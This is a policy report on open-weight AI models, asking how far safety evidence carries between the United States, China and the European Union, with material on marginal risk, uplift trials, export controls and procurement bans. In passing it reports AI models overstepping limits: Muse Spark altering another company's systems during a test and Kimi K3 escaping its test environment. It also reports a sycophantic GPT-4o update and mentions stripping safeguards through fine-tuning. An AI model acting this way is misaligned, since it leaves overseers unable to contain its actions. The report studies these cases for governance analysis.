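# Does AI safety evidence transfer across regions? Open-weight risk in the United States, China and the European Union

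## Open-weight models and what it means for safety evidence to transfer

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, from the United States, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. A closed model stays on its provider's computers, and people can use it only through the provider's service. Both kinds of model can write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs. The same abilities can help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen. Researchers therefore test models for dangerous abilities and try to defeat their safeguards, which are the measures against misuse that developers train into a model or providers place around it. They also run trials to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's success at a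 task.

A safety trial recruits volunteers in a particular place, and a test of safeguards uses prompts in a particular language. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in the United States, China and the European Union can hold the same file under three bodies of law. Officials in each jurisdiction must then decide how far to rely on tests that someone else ran. Evidence transfers when a finding from one jurisdiction soundly supports a decision in another.

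*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, treats the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest between countries, because the models cross borders and no single developer controls them after release. However, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) compared the three jurisdictions and the United Kingdom in *Beyond the Binary* and found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly.

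### Weights, services and recall

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units arranged in layers. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, the model makes predictions on a very large body of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, so the weights come to hold what the model has learned. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. But the file of trained weights costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has it can run the model on their own machines and train it further on examples they choose, which is called fine-tuning.

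An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Developers often withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Some developers attach licences that forbid certain uses, but these are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

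A company can give partial access to a model by offering it only inside an app, letting programmers send requests to it from their own software, or letting customers fine-tune it on the company's machines. Every request then passes through computers the company controls, so it can check who the customer is, screen inputs and outputs, and close accounts. The company can do none of this when someone runs a downloaded copy.

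Hosted models are easier to fix than open-weight models when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Hugging Face and GitHub, sites where developers share models, can remove a file, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and post it elsewhere. A corrected version also protects only the people who choose to install it.

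A developer therefore has almost all of its control over an open-weight model before it publishes the weights. The Chinese developer Z.AI used that control when it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model, then offered wider access through a hosted service, and published the weights last. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is the developer's own account.

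### Diffusion, distillation and marginal risk

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developers who first reach it to other developers, users and countries. Open release spreads capabilities quickly, and much of the world has few other ways to get them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors needed for large-scale AI work. A government without these processors can hardly train a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given date, but it can download an open one or a smaller version. Capabilities also spread when a rival works out the method independently. They could also spread through theft of closed weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no publicly confirmed case up to December 2025.

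Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. An engineer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second, often smaller model to reproduce them. The engineer does not need the first model's weights, so distillation can also copy part of a closed model's ability. The second model has its own weights, and a safety test of the original does not cover it. It may learn the original's skills without learning to refuse the same requests.

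Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that gives instructions any search engine would find adds little risk by doing so, even if the instructions look alarming. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening on openness in AI, sets it out in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk without open models, assesses the existing defences without them, presents evidence of the risk the release would add, considers how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) reported a high-level consensus that openness should be judged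 by marginal risk.

The comparison depends partly on what people in each country can already use. If residents of one country can already buy access to a hosted model of equal ability and residents of another cannot, the same download adds more in the second country. Comparing each release only with the previous one can also hide how risk accumulates. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each release raises the chance of some harm by a tenth of its previous level. Each increase looks tolerable, but after seven releases the chance has nearly doubled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this compounding.

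### The parts of a safety claim

An official who calls a model safe enough to release is judging, knowingly or not, what the model can do, which safeguards are in place, who would misuse it, how well defended their targets are, and how much risk is acceptable. Someone who disagrees with only one of these judgments may reject the conclusion.

Tse and colleagues use a similar division. Their framework consists of an enabling capability, a deployment environment (including regulation and oversight), a threat source, and societal resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A release crosses the risk threshold when capability, environment and threat together exceed what resilience can absorb. They point out that the same model can therefore be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. They offer no scale for any of these quantities and ask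 for a holistic judgement, so two careful analysts could apply the framework to the same model in the same country and reach different conclusions. The framework is more useful for identifying which differences between societies affect risk than for calculating whether a release crosses the threshold.

Open release makes the capability part identical everywhere. The numbers in the file are the same in Shanghai, Lyon and Ohio, and computers that run them with the same settings on the same input will produce essentially the same spread of answers. This holds given the same tools and computing power, which is a real condition. A model that can run code and make fifty attempts at a problem will generally solve more than the same model with one attempt and no tools, and the largest open models need equipment that few individuals own. Compressed versions do run on consumer hardware, but compression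 alters the weights, so strictly speaking the user has a slightly different model. There is also the matter of what to measure. Since a skilled person can train the file further, Tse and colleagues want developers to test for the most that anyone could extract from it, which may be more than the model shows on the day of release. (How well published capability scores capture any of this is a separate problem.)

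Safeguards transfer less well. The model's trained refusals are part of the released weights, though fine-tuning can remove them. Filters and account checks depend on whoever hosts the model, so monitoring a service in one country has no effect on an unmonitored copy in another.

As for who would misuse the model, Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor:

- ordinary users, who depend on ready-made tricks for getting round refusals;
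- skilled developers with modest computing equipment and public fine-tuning tools;
- professional teams that can retrain the whole model;
- well-resourced actors whose means compare with those of a developer.

The mix surely differs between countries, but this part of the claim depends only partly on location. A single professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users anywhere. An attacker in one country can also target a bank in another, so defenders against cyberattacks should worry about people almost anywhere in the world. The risk of an attack that needs a laboratory and physical materials probably depends more on who lives within reach of them.

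Defences also differ. Some suppliers of made-to-order DNA screen requests for dangerous sequences, and some hospitals keep offline backups so they can rebuild after an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a World Economic Forum survey of 409 respondents in 57 countries, whose views of a country's readiness for cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure varied widely by region. The survey measured perceptions, and the report finds little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI.

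### Carrying a result from one population to another

A regulator who discards a foreign trial wastes good evidence, but adopting its headline number unchanged may be a mistake. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a regulator can instead adjust the result for the local population. They call an effect transportable if an analyst can compute it for a target population from an experiment done elsewhere plus observations of the target.

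Their opening example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. New Yorkers, in the example, are older on average, so the overall Los Angeles result does not fit them. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the result for New York is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The asterisk marks the target population. The left side is the probability of outcome y in New York if everybody received treatment x, where do(x) means that the experimenter assigns the treatment instead of letting people choose it. The letter z stands for an age group. For each group, the analyst multiplies the probability measured in the Los Angeles trial by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the products.

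Uplift is the probability of success with the model's help minus the probability of success without it. Both probabilities are sums over groups weighted by the same shares, so the uplift in a target population is the sum of each group's uplift times that group's share of the population.

Suppose a trial finds that a model's help raises success at a harmful task by 2 percentage points for novices and by 15 points for people with relevant training. In country A, 90 per cent of those who might attempt the task are novices and 10 per cent are trained, so the average uplift is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.3 points. In country B the mix is 60 to 40, and the average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 15 = 7.2 points. If both governments tolerate at most 5 points, they can read the same trial of the same model file correctly and still reach different conclusions, with A's government finding support for release and B's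 finding evidence against it.

The weights also affect uncertainty. Trained participants are hard to recruit, so suppose the trial shows only that their uplift is between 10 and 20 points. Country A's average then lies between 2.8 and 3.8, comfortably under the limit. Country B's lies between 5.2 and 9.2, a range four times as wide.

Harm depends on a country's defences as well as on average uplift. Out of 1,000 attempts, the model's help would add 33 successes in A and 72 in B. If B has screening that stops half of all otherwise successful attempts, and A has none, B's figure falls to 36, close to A's 33. A difference in defences can offset a difference in attackers, so a regulator needs to know about both before adopting another country's conclusion.

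This arithmetic assumes that the effect within each group is the same in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show that this assumption can easily fail when the groups are defined by a proxy for the variable that matters. In their second example, the researchers never recorded age and grouped people by language proficiency, which correlates with age. New Yorkers may be much older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same proficiency, and because age affects the response to the treatment, they would respond differently.

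The uplift example has the same weakness. Suppose "trained" means "holds a biology degree", but uplift actually depends on time spent at a laboratory bench. Graduates with bench experience gain 20 points and graduates without it gain 5. In the trial country, two thirds of graduates have this experience, which produces the reported average of 15 points. If only a third of graduates in B have it, their true average uplift is 10 points and the national average is 5.2, not 7.2. The published trial would not reveal the error, because the researchers recorded degrees but not bench experience.

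Pearl and Bareinboim argue that whether a result transfers is a causal question that statistics alone cannot settle, because identical data can arise from different mechanisms that call for different formulas. They propose drawing a diagram of causes and effects, with a marker at every point where the two populations might differ. Leaving out a marker explicitly assumes that the mechanism at that point works the same way in both. If every point needs a marker, the populations have no known mechanism in common and nothing carries over. If none of the differences affects the outcome, the result carries over without adjustment. A capability test of a fixed model file, with fixed tasks, tools and computing power, comes close to this second case, but a trial with human participants usually does not. Pearl and Bareinboim also observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make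 assumptions in private", which leaves a reader in another region with a list of caveats and no statement of what would have to be true for the result to apply.

Open-weight models make the formula harder to apply in practice. It requires the make-up of the target group, which here is the people who might misuse the model, not the whole population. The provider of a closed model can learn something about these people from its logs. Casper and colleagues stress that nobody centrally monitors the use of open weights, and that researchers struggle to trace where models spread or what people do with them. A regulator in B may therefore have an excellent trial from A but have to guess the make-up of the target group in B.

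### Disagreement about facts and about acceptable risk

Governments that reach opposite decisions about the same model may disagree only about the facts. For example, one may estimate that 10 per cent of likely attackers have training while the other estimates 40 per cent, or only one may trust its DNA suppliers to screen orders. Kapoor and colleagues found that part of the dispute over open models arose this way, because earlier studies had covered different parts of the risk analysis and started from different assumptions. Better counts of trained attackers, a repeat of the trial with local participants, or an audit of the screening would narrow such disagreements.

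But if both governments accept the figure of 7.2 points, and one has set its limit at 5 and the other at 10, no test can settle their disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the balance between the benefits and risks of open release depends partly on decision-makers' risk tolerance, and Tse and colleagues likewise expect different actors to reach different conclusions about the same model. A rough way to tell whether two governments disagree about the figures or about the limit is to give each side the other's figures and ask whether its decision would change.

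In practice the two kinds are mixed, as in Gomes's case against restriction. He argues that limiting open weights without providing supervised alternatives pushes users towards channels that nobody oversees, a prediction that evidence can support or undermine. He also gives great weight to the ability of poorer countries to run AI on their own terms. A government that already has its own data centres and developers may value that less without making a factual error.

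## United States: how open weights are treated and which risks the rules put first

A developer in the United States can publish model weights without a federal licence, and Americans can freely download weights that Chinese developers publish. Federal officials have worried about this since at least 2024, at first because they feared that Chinese developers and armed forces would build on American open models. By 2026 they were more concerned that American companies were building products on Chinese ones.

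### From monitoring to promotion

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now, while gathering evidence and keeping the option of acting later. The report's chapter on foreign relations, *Geopolitical Considerations*, sets out the main security concern. The United States restricts chip exports partly to slow the development of military AI in rival countries. A country that can download a finished American model needs fewer chips because someone else has already done the training. Its armed forces could also run the model on isolated networks, where the developer could not see how it was used. NTIA cited a comment from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture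 and training process of Meta's Llama models to train models that performed about as well.

OpenAI gave NTIA an argument for keeping weights closed. OpenAI and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI said would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. NTIA also concluded from the episode that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.

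NTIA also saw a strategic benefit in openness. If foreign governments and companies can use American models for free, they have less reason to build their own or adopt a rival's, and the United States gains influence over how the technology develops. NTIA called the marginal risk to military and intelligence research unknown. Its advice therefore rested on a shortage of evidence, which a more cautious agency could have taken as a reason to hold releases back.

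Six months later, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It combined limits on chip exports with what WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes as new controls on certain closed-weight models. A company would generally have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The rule exempted published weights because, the department said, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks at that time. A company could therefore have posted a model's weights publicly without the licence it would have needed to send them to a single foreign customer. Few companies would have done so just to avoid licensing, because it meant giving away an expensive model.

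On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect two days later. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, within a new rule on the computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that the old one "has never been enforced". The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Diffusion Rule is therefore evidence of what officials were willing to control, but not of whether a licence requirement for weights would have slowed diffusion.

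The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved US policy from tolerating open models to promoting them. The plan argued that open weights let start-ups build without depending on one provider, let companies and agencies keep sensitive data on their own machines, and give academic researchers the access they need for rigorous experiments. It also argued that open models could become the global standard in parts of business and research, and that the United States should make sure the leading ones were American. It left the decision to publish with the developer and proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and universities. NTIA had already made the geopolitical argument for open models, but it also listed military risks, whereas the plan's passage on open models dwells on the benefits.

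### A federal review without open weights

In 2026 the administration set up a voluntary safety review for new AI models. Officials have disclosed little about it, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that it apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese. He attributes the exclusion partly to the chipmaker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association, which campaigned against rumoured restrictions on Chinese models. He also thinks the review is voluntary only in name, because companies that refuse to take part risk export controls or other intervention.

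MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test of version 1.1, a closed model, an outside testing company's misconfiguration gave the model internet access, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after it had opened the model to outside programmers. It plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If the exclusion works as MacCarthy understands it, federal review could cover version 1.1, which Meta can switch off, but not version 1.2, which nobody could recall once its weights were published.

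One objection to including open models is that users can remove their safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so reviewers who test the safeguarded version would learn little about what criminals will run. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked. He replies to the objection that distillation and fine-tuning can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. That is true, but only a closed provider can step in to stop it. A better reply is that if safeguards come off easily, reviewers should test the model without them, which is close to what Tse and colleagues ask of developers.

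Another objection is that a ban on a model that failed its review would be unenforceable, because copies would spread worldwide within minutes and only law-abiding Americans would go without. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban can reach. He concedes that offshore facilities are harder to reach, and proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical risks, using access to the American market as leverage. His argument is convincing for ordinary companies and casual users. But a ban would do much less to stop a professional team or a foreign intelligence service that already has a copy, so its value depends on which of these groups the government most wants to stop.

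### The summer dispute over Chinese models

The restrictions Nvidia and its allies feared were aimed at China. Some officials had suggested export controls and other limits on Chinese open models to retaliate for alleged distillation of American closed models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House preferred to ban specific models on national security grounds.

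On 24 July 2026 technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by more than 200 companies and other organisations. The signatories accept that open weights carry real risks, but they argue against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and because outsiders can find and repair faults in a model they can inspect. They consider distillation a common and legitimate technique, and want the government to deal with unlawful extraction through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions.

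This would let the government pursue a company that used fake accounts to harvest a competitor's outputs without affecting a university that distils its own model. But once a developer has published a model trained on unlawfully extracted outputs, penalizing the developer does not remove the model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. The letter also contains no measurements of how much open models help defenders, and The Decoder notes that most of the big technology companies behind it have business interests in open models. Closed-model companies have commercial interests too. According to the same New York Times reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which are much cheaper than theirs, although OpenAI had signed the letter.

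The Entity List names foreign organisations that American suppliers may not sell to without a licence that is hard to get. In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held off because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters reporting cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Listing DeepSeek would have made it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not in itself have stopped Americans from downloading its existing models. By mid-October 2026, the government had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

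### Procurement bans and Congress

The federal government did act as a customer. On the day the industry letter appeared, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. (One outlet, CyberScoop, dates his letter to 26 June.) The public learned of the order only when the department published it in October, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) notes that the order does not cover the agencies' national security systems. The Defense Information Systems Agency had already banned DeepSeek in January 2025, and Congress had restricted it on intelligence systems late that year, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency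 systems*.

Most of the evidence in the order concerns DeepSeek's hosted service. Mullin wrote that the company collects personal information from users and stores data in China, where the government has wide powers to demand it. He added that prompts could carry sensitive material to Beijing, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. None of this happens when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own machines with no connection to DeepSeek. But the order also requires agencies to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). That wording appears to cover tools American companies build on the open weights. Contractors who find such a product in their government work must report it within three business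 days.

Mullin's one claim about the models themselves was that they may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. He cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The app and the weights come from the same company but are different pieces of software, so a flaw in the app is not evidence of a flaw in the weights. An official could still defend the broad order on the administrative ground that it is easier to enforce than one that requires agencies to check how each copy runs.

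China's commerce ministry objected to the order on 21 October, complaining that Washington had stretched the concept of national security to suppress Chinese businesses, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry described a ban on products from Chinese AI companies generally, but the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates.

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China released the results of a seven-month investigation. They urged the government to ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Neither proposal would stop an ordinary company from using the models.

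The chairmen have little time left to act on this, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and will take over the committees in January. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk framework, but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three AI-related bills to the year-end defence package. All three cover chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

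### State laws and catastrophic misuse

States have gone further than Congress on catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful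 human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a developer that posts weights must produce the same documents as one that offers a hosted service. But two of the duties are much less effective once the weights are public. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft, which no longer serves a purpose after release. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, but it has no logs from downloaded copies and may never learn of incidents involving them.

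The law contains a version of the marginal-risk test. It disregards information from a model if people can find substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a rival's open model. Excluding other models as sources guards against risk building up from one release to the next.

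New York's RAISE Act, as amended, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, and neither requires a licence to publish weights. California's compute threshold may also miss distilled models, which can get much of their ability from a larger model while using fewer than 10^26 operations in their own training.

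### The evidence behind each federal concern

Federal officials' statements and actions suggest that competition with China comes first, including fears of losing the technological lead and of depending on a rival. Cyberattack comes third for open weights. The federal review excludes these models, which would be unlikely if cyberattack came first.

Officials' concern about the US technological lead has shifted from Llama, which worried NTIA, to distillation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of "industrial-scale" distillation of American frontier models. ExecutiveGov reports that they named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware. The House investigators cited federal findings that Chinese developers had used proxy networks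 and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs. This is evidence that extraction took place, but it does not measure how much ability the Chinese models gained. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) nevertheless found that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. Moonshot denies this for its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how well the same model performs when trained without the disputed data.

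The House report has better evidence on dependence, at least on how widely Americans use Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives the main figures. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, told the investigators that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The investigators think router data could drastically understate use, since it leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. It could also overstate use, because customers who sign up for a router are probably the most inclined to shop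 around for a cheap model.

The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese suppliers whose equipment Congress later paid American telephone carriers to remove. The comparison only partly fits, because a network operator needs its supplier for parts and updates, whereas downloaded weights keep working whatever happens to their publisher. American users do depend on Chinese developers for future models, and would be exposed if those developers stopped publishing weights or began to charge for them. The House Homeland Security Committee says that a "monetization phase" has already begun.

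Officials have offered the least evidence on security. The House report says that the risks are growing and that ordinary evaluations may miss them. Uren finds this vague because any AI system could have hidden faults, wherever its developer is based. The Decoder wrote in the summer that even Kimi K3 trailed leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks, but it accepted that the security case for bans could prove valid in time. MacCarthy cites researchers who found that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Some American users already assume that the models could be unsafe. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks model files cryptographically.

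## China: how open weights are treated and which risks the rules put first

The Chinese companies behind these models face separate controls on what their AI services may tell the public in China and on which technology they may export. A 2023 regulation covers the services. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding the core technology of large models, including their weights, to the list of technologies that need an export licence.

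### Content rules for public services

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers the public in China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. A provider must uphold "core socialist values" and keep its service from producing material that incites subversion, endangers national security or promotes terrorism, among other things. The provider must train its models on lawfully obtained data. When it finds illegal output, it must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator.

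The measures exclude companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer that only posts weights for others to download is not running a public service, so the measures appear not to apply to it. They apply to whoever uses the weights to build a chatbot for Chinese users. The measures also do not require testing what a model could do for an attacker who runs it privately.

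The content rules can still affect the weights indirectly, because a developer may publish the same model that it offers as a chatbot in China. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have some political restrictions built into their weights at release. Anyone abroad who downloads the weights gets these restrictions too, although fine-tuning can weaken them. The security assessment is much less useful to a foreign regulator, because it covers a hosted service with the provider's filters running.

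Chinese guidance covers more kinds of risk than the regulation does. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that flaws in a foundation model can pass into the products other people build on it, which matters most for a model that anyone can download. But the framework is not binding, so publishing weights without following it does not in itself break the law.

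### Xi's speech and the unsettled balance

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks some listeners read too much into that line when they concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks. Xi offered four views on international AI development. The first concerned openness and shared benefit, but the second called for stronger risk awareness and for AI that stays secure and controllable. He closed by asking for better measures against loss of control, a phrase that in Chinese official usage covers more than an AI system escaping human control.

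The wording on open source also goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, which predated large language models and referred to open-source development in general. The pairing of development with security is even older, and the 2023 measures commit the state to "equal emphasis" on the two. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and has not yet decided how much of one to give up for the other.

He also infers that the Chinese government must have considered the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because it could have stopped the companies from publishing the weights, by law or by other means. That is probably right, but outsiders can't tell from the releases whether officials tested the models and accepted the results or never tested them. A foreign regulator who counted Beijing's permission as evidence of safety would be assuming that officials had tested the models.

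Officials also had reasons unrelated to safety for allowing the releases. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and undercut American companies' prices. They help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies with too few chips to serve many users while training the next model, since people who download the weights supply their own computing power.

Webster doubts that the Communist Party will turn against open weights once dissidents can use them, as foreign observers often predict. Chinese internet users pass through several layers of identity checks and surveillance before they can reach a large audience, so the authorities could probably trace an attempt to mobilise people, with or without AI. The most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. He also argues that if discontent were too widespread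 for targeted repression to contain, the Party would be in danger anyway.

The first of these reasons is by far the strongest. A dissident does not need a frontier model to write leaflets, since a compressed model on a laptop would do, with its political training removed if necessary. But the laptop would not help distribute them, and the state's controls are on distribution. Because the argument depends on those controls, it supports a prediction about Beijing but gives little basis for predicting how a government without them would view the same weights.

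Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger, though in August he saw no sign that they had been decisive. Two months later, the ministries proposed banning exports of some AI hacking technology.

### The proposed controls on model technology

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export has two parts. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 edition, exporters may not send technologies in the first part abroad at all, while those in the longer second part face restrictions. In practice, exporters need a licence for a restricted technology. The government added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times article *China plans AI export curbs to exert control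 over key tech* (2026).

Announcement 48, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued on 16 October 2026, proposes 40 additions to China's technology export catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six of the AI technologies as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

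The entry that matters most for open weights restricts the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for training a model or running it faster. A model falls under the entry if

- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP,
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

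Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe the three tests as alternatives and treat "important data" as a separate matter, as does the American law firm Akin in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), which quotes the draft's Chinese wording, also finds that any one of the three is enough. The Straits Times instead reports that the draft covers models trained on important data that also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. On that reading, a huge model trained entirely on public web pages would not be covered. The newspaper seems to have merged two entries.

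The compute test currently catches nothing. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The size test already catches four models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Large models can use so little compute because of a design called mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. A common estimate of training compute is

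C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active at a time and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. One of the two Qwen models is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which by the usual naming convention means 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the estimate comes to 6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need about 5 × 10^26, well over the threshold.

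The number of parameters therefore identifies the leading Chinese models better than compute does, but a developer can choose that number. ChinaTalk notes that a company could keep its models just under 2 trillion parameters. Doing so would conflict with Alibaba's plans, announced in September, for models of 5 to 10 trillion.

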